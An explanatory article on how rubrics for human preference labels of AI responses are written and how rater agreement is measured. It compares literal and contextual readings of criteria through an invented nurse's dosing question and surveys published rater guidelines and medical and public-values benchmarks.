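# Consistency and Context in Rubrics for Human Preference Labels of AI Outputs

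## Preference labels, rubrics and the measurement of agreement

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one response from a language model is better than another, or a score that implies such a judgement. AI developers collect many of these labels to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new response. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

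The people who supply the labels (also called raters, annotators or labellers) work from a rubric, which is a set of written instructions and criteria that define "better". A criterion is one item that a response can meet, partly meet or fail. Without a rubric, raters must largely decide for themselves what "better" means. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the latitude left to raters "alignment discretion", and observe that raters typically get only limited instructions along with the question of which output is better. A strict rubric reduces this discretion, but raters who stick to its wording will agree with one another even when following it leads to the wrong label. A looser rubric lets raters consider who is asking and why, but two raters may then consider different things.

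### The path of one label

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, the developer collects preference data and uses them to train a reward model. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

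To collect a single preference label, the developer takes a prompt and has a model write two responses to it. A rater reads the prompt and both responses, consults the rubric and picks a response. The stored record holds the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, but normally not the rater's reasons. Buyl and colleagues regard this as a serious loss because nobody can later tell which considerations the rater weighed against each other.

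A single preference label can depend on a good deal of preparation. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the researchers screened applicants with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). When aims conflicted, as with a request for something potentially harmful, the researchers asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same pair of responses could therefore receive opposite labels at the two stages, with both labels correct under the instructions.

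RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model the format of answering, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. This leaves preference labels to cover largely style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to quantify. AI judges, language models that apply a rubric, also do part of the labelling, mainly because they cost less than human raters.

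To turn picks into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, the numbers that the reward model assigns to the two responses to a given prompt. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so a reward means little on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns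 against treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. If four in five raters pick A, the best-fitting lead in reward for A is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. If every rater picks A, the fit keeps improving as the lead grows, so only other constraints on training limit the lead. Unanimity therefore pushes the rewards further apart than a split vote does. The formula has no term for the rater or the rubric, so a pick based on careful thought about the request counts as much as one based on looking for a required phrase.

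### The nurse and the paracetamol dose

In an invented example, an intensive-care nurse mentions her job in the prompt and asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. Response A gives a precise answer with the relevant cautions, including which patients need a lower limit. It does not tell her to see a doctor. Response B is vague about the dose but says "consult a doctor". The rubric contains the criterion "the response must advise consulting a doctor".

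A literal reading applies the criterion by its wording alone, so the label goes to B because only B meets it. A contextual reading also considers the criterion's purpose, the request and the user's situation. The criterion presumably exists to stop lay people from dosing themselves on a chatbot's advice. The nurse administers drugs professionally, works alongside doctors and has asked for a number, so on this reading the label goes to A.

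If all the raters read the rubric literally, they agree perfectly, and the reward model learns to score a vague deferral above an exact answer. Most raters would probably get this case right if they considered the context, but each would then have to decide how much weight to give what a user says about her job, and the next prompt may come from someone who sounds like a nurse but isn't one.

Buyl and colleagues illustrate a related problem with the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Their raters have three principles: be accurate, refer the user to experts, and reduce the user's anxiety. All three are sensible, but the preferred response depends on how a rater ranks them. In the nurse's case, raters can disagree even with a single criterion, because they may interpret it differently.

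### Four measures of agreement

Researchers measure how much raters disagree by having them judge the same items independently and comparing the results. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had produced none of that data and had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

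*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which people compared summaries, reports a similar figure of 72% agreement between labellers in the training data. The researchers also compared summaries themselves, and agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons, but those judgements were no longer independent. Since the same kind of rater made both the hardest and easiest comparisons, the gap between 65% and 80% came from the choice of pairs.

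Percentage agreement also gives credit for luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree on about half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. Pe is calculated by multiplying the shares of items to which the two raters gave each label, then adding the products across labels. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

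Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. For each item, it takes the proportion of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters pick A and the third picks B, one of the three pairs agrees, so that item scores one third. The average over all items is Po. For Pe, Fleiss pools everyone's labels, squares each label's share of the total and adds the squares. The rest of the formula stays the same.

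Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if raters assigned their labels at random. Unlike a plain kappa, which treats all mismatches alike, alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account. On a five-point scale treated as having equal intervals, scores of 4 and 5 count as a squared difference of 1, and scores of 1 and 5 as 16. Alpha can also be calculated when ratings are missing, which is useful in labelling projects where each rater sees only some of the items. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared alpha with Fleiss' kappa on simulated ratings. With complete data, the two were practically identical. When the researchers deleted half the ratings at random in three scenarios, Fleiss' kappa missed the true value by more than 20% in each, while alpha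 stayed within 1%.

### Why kappas from different tasks cannot be ranked

Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs of responses and agree on 80. Their kappa still depends on how often they pick A.

| | Each rater picks A 50 times | Each rater picks A 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 pairs | 80 pairs |
| Both pick B | 40 pairs | 0 pairs |
| They differ | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
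| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the balanced case, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for A plus the same for B, or 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. In the skewed case, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The observed agreement of 0.80 is slightly lower than that, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Fleiss' kappa gives the same two values here, and Krippendorff's alpha is within 0.01 of both.

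The negative score reflects a real disagreement about B, despite 80% overall agreement. Each rater chose B ten times, but they never chose it for the same pair.

Statisticians have known for decades that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most items fall into one category. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate this with constructed tables in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. With 85% agreement, kappa was 0.70 when the two categories were about equally common and 0.32 when most items fell into one of them. In an even more unbalanced table, kappa was −0.05 despite 90% agreement.

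Rubric studies often have to compare agreement on evenly split labels with agreement on lopsided ones. If the developer shuffles which response appears as A, choices between two responses tend to split almost evenly between A and B. Yes-or-no criteria can be lopsided, since nearly every response may meet one criterion and hardly any may meet another. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on both kinds of label, although its 46 paid annotators were grading search results and not AI responses. Their grades implied a choice between two lists of documents, and pairs of annotators agreed on that choice 72.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.421. One of the written questions was whether a document fully resolved the searcher's need. Annotators said yes in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411. This kappa is nearly equal to the first, but it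 implies that pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time.

Schmidt and colleagues also computed Gwet's AC1 for that question and got 0.846. This alternative coefficient depends less on how common each answer is, but it has its own weakness. In the table above, it is 0.60 for the balanced raters and 0.76 for the skewed ones, even though the skewed pair never agreed on a B. Reporting the counts, or separate agreement figures for each label, is safer than switching coefficients.

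The same care is needed when researchers explain away a low kappa. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' written behaviour specifications, had human raters label 60 samples. Their kappas looked low, which the researchers attributed to one label dominating because most responses complied. This is plausible, but when violations are rare, a low kappa can also mean that raters disagree about which responses are violations, and identifying violations is much of the purpose of such a rubric.

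Kappas from different tasks therefore cannot be ranked directly. A value of 0.4 on a rarely met criterion may reflect steadier raters than 0.5 on an evenly split choice, but the coefficient alone cannot show whether it does. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong for Cohen's kappa. For Krippendorff's alpha, *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) repeats Krippendorff's advice that 0.80 is satisfactory and anything under 0.67 is poor. Zapf and colleagues urge caution with all such cut-offs because the values depend strongly on how common each category is. Comparing two rubrics on the same items is sounder, provided the reader also checks whether the new rubric changed the share of each label.

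### Agreement and validity

Validity is whether labels capture the quality they are meant to capture, and none of these coefficients measures it. To measure it, researchers need to compare raters' labels with a reference, such as labels from experts they have reason to trust.

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate their labels can be, but high agreement does not show that the labels are valid. If every pair has one correct label, one of the two raters above must be wrong on each of the 20 pairs where they differ. At least 20 of their 200 labels are therefore errors, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. On the other 80 pairs they may both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be as low as 10%. For example, the raters who all choose the vague response to the nurse agree perfectly, yet none of their labels is correct.

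Adding raters reduces only some kinds of error. In the summarisation project, taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote can correct one labeller's mistake, but not a misreading of the rubric that all three share.

A rater's misreading of a criterion can be hard to notice, even when the criterion is a single word. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each may be consistent, giving the same answer to the same item a month later, and still be measuring something the developer did not ask about. Repeating the items will not expose this, but asking raters how they interpret the criterion might.

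Ghafouri and colleagues argue from such cases that researchers should check validity before, or at least while, improving methods of combining labels. They also show that the choice of raters can change the results. In their analysis of two existing datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is reason to distrust the original majority, though it does not prove the new one correct. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a plain difference in quality, where raters probably do hold stable preferences.

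### Prescriptive and opinion-based guidelines

The arithmetic about errors assumed that each pair has a correct label, but whether it does depends on what the developer wants the labels for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. Prescriptive guidelines are meant to get raters to apply one specified standard, while opinion-based guidelines, which they call "descriptive", are meant to collect raters' own views.

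Both aims are legitimate. A company that moderates posts under a published policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever the raters think of it. A researcher studying how views of hateful language vary across a population needs the raters' own views, and giving them rules to follow would distort the results. Röttger and colleagues object to collecting labels without choosing between these aims, because the resulting data neither show clearly how opinions vary nor follow any one standard consistently.

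Disagreement means different things under prescriptive and opinion-based guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, it is an error to trace, either to a rater who misapplied the instructions or to instructions that were unclear or incomplete. Agreement is then a useful, if noisy, sign of quality, and detailed guidelines can raise it a great deal, as Röttger and colleagues found in an experiment with hate-speech posts. Under opinion-based guidelines, disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure. Kappa then gives some indication of how subjective the task is, but little of whether the raters did it well. Taking a majority vote would discard the minority views that the researcher set out to record.

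In a prescriptive project, a split between A and B on the nurse's question would be a reason to re-examine the criterion and perhaps add an exception for clinicians. Raters in an opinion-based project would instead be asked which response they would rather receive. Nurses and lay people might well answer differently, and neither group would be mistaken.

Prescriptive guidelines do not by themselves require a literal reading. Suppose a criterion favours responses that include a warning, and response A, written for an expert, omits it. A rater who picks A because the criterion was meant to protect lay people is still applying the developer's standard. Another rater may record the same preference because she finds such warnings patronising, in which case she has substituted her own opinion for that standard.

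## How rubrics for rating model responses are written

A developer who wants raters to apply the same standard has to write it down and decide how much each part of the rubric leaves to the rater's judgment. Some rubrics are little more than a question about which response is more helpful, while others are well over a hundred pages long. Most are built from the same few parts, each of which can be tested on the nurse's question about paracetamol.

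### Criteria and scale points

A criterion specifies which feature of a response counts. With the criterion "the response must advise consulting a doctor", the rater decides only whether the response contains a referral, not whether a referral matters. This can still take judgement. If response A had told the nurse to "check with the prescriber", raters might have disagreed about whether that counted as a referral.

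Criteria that combine two demands are harder to apply. With "states the dose and recommends a doctor", for example, raters have to decide which half matters more when one response meets only the first demand and the other meets only the second. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *RubricBench* by allowing only one constraint per criterion. To build a set of 1,147 response pairs for testing AI judges, they had human annotators write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for the request behind each pair. Two annotators worked on each request independently, and a senior reviewer then merged their versions and removed anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential.

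The annotators saw only the request, so they could not tailor a criterion to one of the responses. They also wrote down requirements that the user had implied but not stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. With this method, the rubric writer interprets the context once, and raters can then apply the criteria literally. A rubric writer who had read the nurse's message would probably leave out the criterion about consulting a doctor. Someone writing a general rubric cannot make that adjustment, because they have to write the criteria before seeing any particular request.

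A scale offers several grades instead of yes or no. A scale for safety advice might give 0 for none, 1 for a general suggestion to see a doctor and 2 for cautions specific to the question. Response A would earn 2 and response B 1, so even a rater who read the scale literally would favour the better answer to the nurse.

Raters still have to place borderline cases. In the rubric for toxic text in the appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2 meant "unambiguously toxic" and a 1 included text that "could be considered toxic by some people". A rater who found a text plainly offensive but expected others to disagree could justify either grade. The same rubric had a seven-point scale for how plausibly a text continued its opening, but OpenAI described only grades 1, 4 and 7, so raters had to work out the other four.

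### Weights, priorities and exceptions

When a rubric has several criteria, someone has to decide how to combine them. If the rubric's author assigns points to each criterion, the rater has no say in that decision. The points below are invented.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | Points favouring the dose | Points favouring referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | Met | Not met | 5 | 3 |
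| Names patients who need a lower limit | Met | Not met | 3 | 2 |
| Advises consulting a doctor | Not met | Met | 2 | 6 |
| Score for A | | | 8 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Score for B | | | 2 of 10 | 6 of 11 |

Even if raters agreed on all six yes-or-no answers, the label would go to A with one set of points and to B with the other. Perfect agreement between raters would therefore not show that the author had chosen the wrong points.

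Adding up points also lets a response make up for one failure by doing well elsewhere. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each case, limits this by giving zero to any response that meets too few of the criteria.

An order of priority, such as harmlessness before helpfulness, is a simpler way to settle conflicts. Raters don't have to weigh the two against each other, but they still have to decide what counts as harm, so two raters can follow the same order and pick different responses. A rater who thinks giving any dose without a referral is risky will judge response A less harmless and pick B. A rater who considers accurate information harmless will see no conflict and pick A.

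Rubric writers add exceptions where they expect a rule to give the wrong result. Adding "unless the user is a clinician" to the referral criterion would settle the nurse's case for every rater who believes her, but raters would still have to decide how much evidence of her job they need and what to do about a pharmacy student or someone caring for a sick parent.

### Worked examples, "does not apply" and reasons

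A worked example pairs a request with a response and explains how to judge it. It can convey the meaning of a word such as "cautious" better than a definition, but raters have to decide which other cases it applies to. If the only example about medicines has an anxious parent asking the question and a highly rated response that refers her to a doctor, some raters will conclude that every question about a dose calls for a referral. A second example, in which a clinician asks, would show them which questions the author thinks call for one.

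A "does not apply" option lets raters avoid marking a response down for omitting something the user did not need. If a rater marks the referral criterion as not applicable to the nurse, and the developer then drops it from the total, response A earns every remaining point in the table and B earns none, whichever set of points is used. Raters may disagree about when a criterion applies, which moves their disagreement to an earlier step.

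Asking raters to give reasons leaves the choice to them but makes it possible to check. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) tested a strict form of this on 200 sentences from news articles. Two annotators labelled each sentence subjective or objective in the usual way. Two others recorded which of 12 written guidelines applied, and the researchers derived the labels from those records.

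With the usual method, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 in one batch of sentences and 0.62 in the other. For labels derived from the guidelines, it was 0.46 and 0.58. For the choice of guidelines, it was 0.29 and 0.39. In most cases where annotators chose different guidelines, they still arrived at the same label, so the labels alone would not have shown the disagreement. The two annotators who used the usual method reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

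Labeling 100 sentences took about 150 minutes when raters recorded guidelines, compared with 60 when they did not. The study had only two people per method, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from differences between the people. Its sentences were also not AI responses. Still, it shows that raters can agree on a label without agreeing on how the written standard leads to it.

### The instructions of 2022

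The rater instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2022 differed greatly in how much they left to the rater's judgment. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) states that Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions to define "helpfulness" and "harmfulness". The crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and picked one of two replies at each turn, so each rater was also the user. A nurse who asked about paracetamol, for example, would have judged the answers knowing what she needed.

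The crowdworkers did have some written guidance. They were to use their "overall judgment" to choose the more helpful and honest response, and they had a page of worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The notes praise a reply that gives sound advice and suggests a vet or trainer if serious problems arise, and add that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should "encourage you to seek expert advice". A rater could cite that line in favour of response B, but could equally prefer A because, according to the same page, the assistant should help as a friend or an expert on the subject would.

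Anthropic collected labels for helpfulness and harmlessness separately instead of ranking one above the other. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the *more harmful* one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. No rater had to trade one against the other, but the two still conflicted when the researchers trained on both datasets. The researchers believed that asking for the better response in one dataset and the worse in the other made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommended asking for the better response in both.

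Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of choices, which they called poor. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among its training labellers. Anthropic had not selected crowdworkers for agreement, and when it later had them review one another's conversations, it found agreement a poor guide to quality. Crowdworkers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between responses was harder, so dismissing them would have made the data easier and less useful.

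The guidance also had limited effect. In one worked example, the researchers warned crowdworkers that the assistant often made up websites, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT mostly judged responses to requests written by other people, and they had fuller definitions. "Helpful" meant following the user's intention and helping to solve the task, which included answering the question the user meant to ask. "Truthful" meant accurate and not misleading. "Harmless" meant not causing harm to people, property, institutions or the environment, which included not giving bad real-world advice.

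The instructions ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness only in the final evaluation. Even then, labellers could prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided it was not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice.

For the nurse's question, a labeller who thought response A was even slightly riskier than B would normally have had to choose B in the final evaluation, however useful A was. The exception depended on the subject, so the nurse's job did not affect whether it applied. A labeller who judged A both accurate and safe would have faced no trade-off and could have picked it at either stage.

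For borderline cases, the otherwise prescriptive guidelines told labellers to ask which output they "would rather receive from a customer assistant", which is a matter of opinion. This question lets labellers settle a hard comparison, but a labeller who isn't a nurse, for example, may well prefer a different answer from the one a nurse needs.

OpenAI also stopped asking labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. Labellers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. These were easier to answer from the text alone, although "gives harmful advice" remained on the form. Most of the problems these questions covered were too rare for the researchers to detect significant differences between models.

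Both sets of instructions are now outdated. Anthropic later developed Constitutional AI, in which, as Buyl and colleagues describe it, language models label responses using a written list of principles. For each comparison, the model applies only one principle drawn from the list. More generally, researchers have moved from a few broad definitions towards checklists, often with criteria written for a single request and applied by an AI judge. Human raters still use general instructions too, and a leak in 2025 revealed one company's in unusual detail.

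### Apple's leaked guidelines

Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises a confidential 170-page document, dated 27 January 2025, for people who rate responses from Apple's digital assistants. Raters first assess the user's request, then grade each response for following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Finally, they compare two responses, choosing from "much better", "better", "slightly better" and "same".

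Many of the grades have concrete limits. A response can miss a requested word count by about 5% and still be graded as fully following the instructions. If the user supplies a passage to work from, raters grade a response that adds outside facts as "not truthful", even when those facts are correct. This literal rule is sensible because it removes a choice that raters would otherwise make differently.

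The rating software enforces some decisions. It rejects the top satisfaction grade for any response that the rater has marked as less than fully truthful, badly written, contrary to the instructions or even slightly harmful. A rater who cautiously marked the precise answer to the nurse as "maybe harmful" could not call it highly satisfying. This keeps each rater's grades consistent, but it also lets an early mistake affect the final grade.

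Apple's guidelines leave room for context elsewhere. Raters have to infer instructions that the user only implied, and the "maybe harmful" rating explicitly calls for judgement. According to Search Engine Land, an emotionally aware response may outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better, but truthful and safe responses should always outrank misleading or harmful ones. These rules are compatible when the emotionally aware response is also accurate. If it contains a small error, the rater has to decide whether the error makes it misleading. Raters are also supposed to ask which response they would rather receive if they were the user, as in OpenAI's 2022 guidelines.

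This is a journalist's account of a leaked document, and it gives no figures for rater agreement. Apple did not respond to a request for comment before publication. Little is public about companies' current instructions to raters, so it is hard to judge how typical Apple's are.

### Criteria by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a much more open example of criteria written for individual requests. It is a test of health advice, not a set of training labels, but comparing the scores of two responses can produce a preference label. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth positive or negative points and is judged as met or not met. GPT-4.1 normally acts as the judge, and the score compares the points earned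 with those available.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-generated summaries that Google places above search results. About 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a shared set. About 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

The researchers also repeated their analysis without the criteria about seeking or referring to care, which they identified mainly by phrases such as "see a doctor". In 247 summaries, about 7%, these had been the only criteria for accuracy and completeness. Judging a response only by whether it sends the user to a professional may be right for someone with chest pain, but a good answer to the nurse would lose marks.

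To check the AI judge, OpenAI had physicians grade responses on the shared set of 34 "consensus" criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Most cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Pooling all the criteria gives a rough kappa of a little under 0.4. HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, lower than the 77.5% implied by these cases, so the paper presumably used a different calculation. Neither figure covers the conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of the rubric.

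Physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking missing context (30.0% of cases) and least on hedging (19.2%), with emergency referrals in between (25.8%). Differences between criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians differed little in overall leniency. Most of the disagreement was specific to the case, so rewriting the worst criterion or replacing the harshest grader would have removed little of it.

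The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the request lacked context or was ambiguous as when it had no such uncertainty. Medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, which suggests that physicians can apply a criterion more consistently to an unsettled medical question than to a user whose situation they have to guess. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would leave most disagreements in place.

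### Criteria from the public

Physicians have medical expertise that most people lack, but there may be no experts on questions of values. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, instead asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to help write the criteria. Participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 value-sensitive prompts. For each prompt, they then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something the response should do), and could add their own.

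Language models helped remove unusable entries, including an instruction to "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. Some were much more specific than a general rule about referrals. For a user who wanted to forge documents to adopt a child from Guatemala, one criterion was that the response should recommend experts in Guatemalan adoption law.

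Other criteria contradicted each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the Islamic context. The researchers kept such conflicts in the full version of the dataset. They also made a core version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, using language models and human review to merge and select them. The core version for the Senegal prompt includes a criterion about how polygyny affects gender equality, although the user asked only about economic advantages.

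The full version thus records opinions, and the core version turns them into something closer to a prescriptive standard. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Scoring with the full version also weights each criterion by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Participants never saw the criteria that others added, so each added criterion had only one rating.

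The researchers then had 982 people, some of them new to the project, rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, and the two versions performed almost equally well. The criteria evidently captured something people cared about. Both HealthBench and CoVal are research releases, and neither includes the instructions OpenAI gives the raters who label its training data.

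### How developers revise a rubric

The first draft of a rubric rarely covers a case like the nurse's, so developers usually try it on a small sample. Several raters label the same items independently, and the developer picks out the ones they disagree on. The raters explain their choices, the developer rewrites the unclear criterion, and everyone labels again. Ruggeri and colleagues describe it as standard practice to discuss edge cases repeatedly, then keep the guidelines fixed during the main labelling.

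If the developer adds an exception for clinicians after raters disagree about the nurse's question, the next trial should include new items, since raters may now agree on that question only because they remember discussing it. The developer also needs to check any labels made before the change. Otherwise, the reward model is trained on labels from two standards, with no indication of which standard was used for each label.

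Clearer wording can resolve a disagreement caused by misunderstanding, but when people understand a rule and object to it, the developer has to decide whose view prevails. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Some disagreements pointed to wording that OpenAI could clarify, and others led to proposals for changing the content. It adopted some of those proposals, postponed some and rejected others.

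The method can also miss mistakes that all the raters share, because it starts from disagreement. If every rater in the trial picks the vague response to the nurse, the developer has no disagreement to discuss. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by checking criteria against responses that weren't used to write them, which can expose a bad criterion even when raters apply it uniformly.

Developers often revise instructions while labelling is under way. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its regular crowdworkers over Slack. OpenAI amended its InstructGPT instructions when they proved confusing. Its toxicity rubric still contains an inconsistency that may date from an earlier draft. The scale for plausible continuation is 0 to 2 in the introduction but 1 to 7 in the descriptions. In a later example, a 2 counts as plausible, although it is near the bottom of the seven-point scale.

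Apple's guidelines also changed quickly. Version 3.1 appeared in September 2024 and version 3.2 in November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025), and the leaked version 3.3 followed in January. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* covers a further revision in March 2025. Politico reported that this revision changed the guidance on subjects such as diversity programmes, elections and vaccines, but Apple denied changing its policy. The head of TransPerfect, a contractor that employs some of the raters, said the company had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. An update can change how raters read a criterion without changing policy, but no figures for rater agreement before and after these updates are public.

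## Where literal and contextual readings of a criterion part

No matter how often a developer revises a rubric, raters will meet responses that its author did not foresee. Legal philosophers studied this problem long before AI developers faced it, because judges also have to apply general words to particular cases.

### Why a rule does not settle its own application

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park to argue that a general word has a settled core and an uncertain edge, or penumbra. He called this feature of language "open texture". A car falls within the core of "vehicle", so an official can simply apply the words. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI, lists toy cars, bicycles and war-memorial tanks among the uncertain cases, where on Hart's account a judge has to use discretion.

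Defining "vehicle" helps only partly, because the definition also consists of general words. If it is "any wheeled means of transport", someone still has to decide whether a child's scooter counts. *Metis AI* (2026) cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's more radical argument that any action can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation, so the shared practice of the people who use the rule settles new cases. A developer could add a note explaining "concise", and another explaining the note, but would still depend on raters having learned to use both in the same way.

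Literal and contextual readings of a criterion are more likely to differ when its words are abstract. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's theory to AI, observes that "helpfulness" and "bias" are much harder to specify than "vehicle". Hart relied partly on precedent to settle such questions. Once a court has ruled on whether a bicycle is a vehicle, later judges have a decision to follow. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further and treats decided cases as more important than the general rule. Worked examples can play a similar role in a rubric, but raters' own decisions usually can't because the next rater never sees them.

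Literal reading resembles textualism in law. Textualists start from the ordinary meaning of the words, but they don't read each word in isolation. *Speaking of Language* (2026) asks whether the park rule covers skateboards, and whether the context shows how broad the category is. Two people who both mean to follow the wording can therefore disagree about what it covers, and so can AI judges. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI judges' default readings were broad for some rules and narrow for others.

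### Rules that cover too much or too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases its purpose gives reason to cover. If the park rule is meant to keep visitors safe and undisturbed, it is over-inclusive because it keeps out an ambulance, and under-inclusive because it lets in a loud generator.

Read literally, the criterion "the response must advise consulting a doctor" penalises a precise answer to a nurse who didn't need the referral. It also gives full credit to a response that tells a lay person to take twice the safe dose of paracetamol and then suggests seeing a doctor. An exception for clinicians would fix only the first problem.

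A developer could instead ask for "appropriate safety advice" and let raters decide what is appropriate. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared these two ways of writing law. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it forbids before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so a rule is more likely to be worth its cost when many similar cases will come up.

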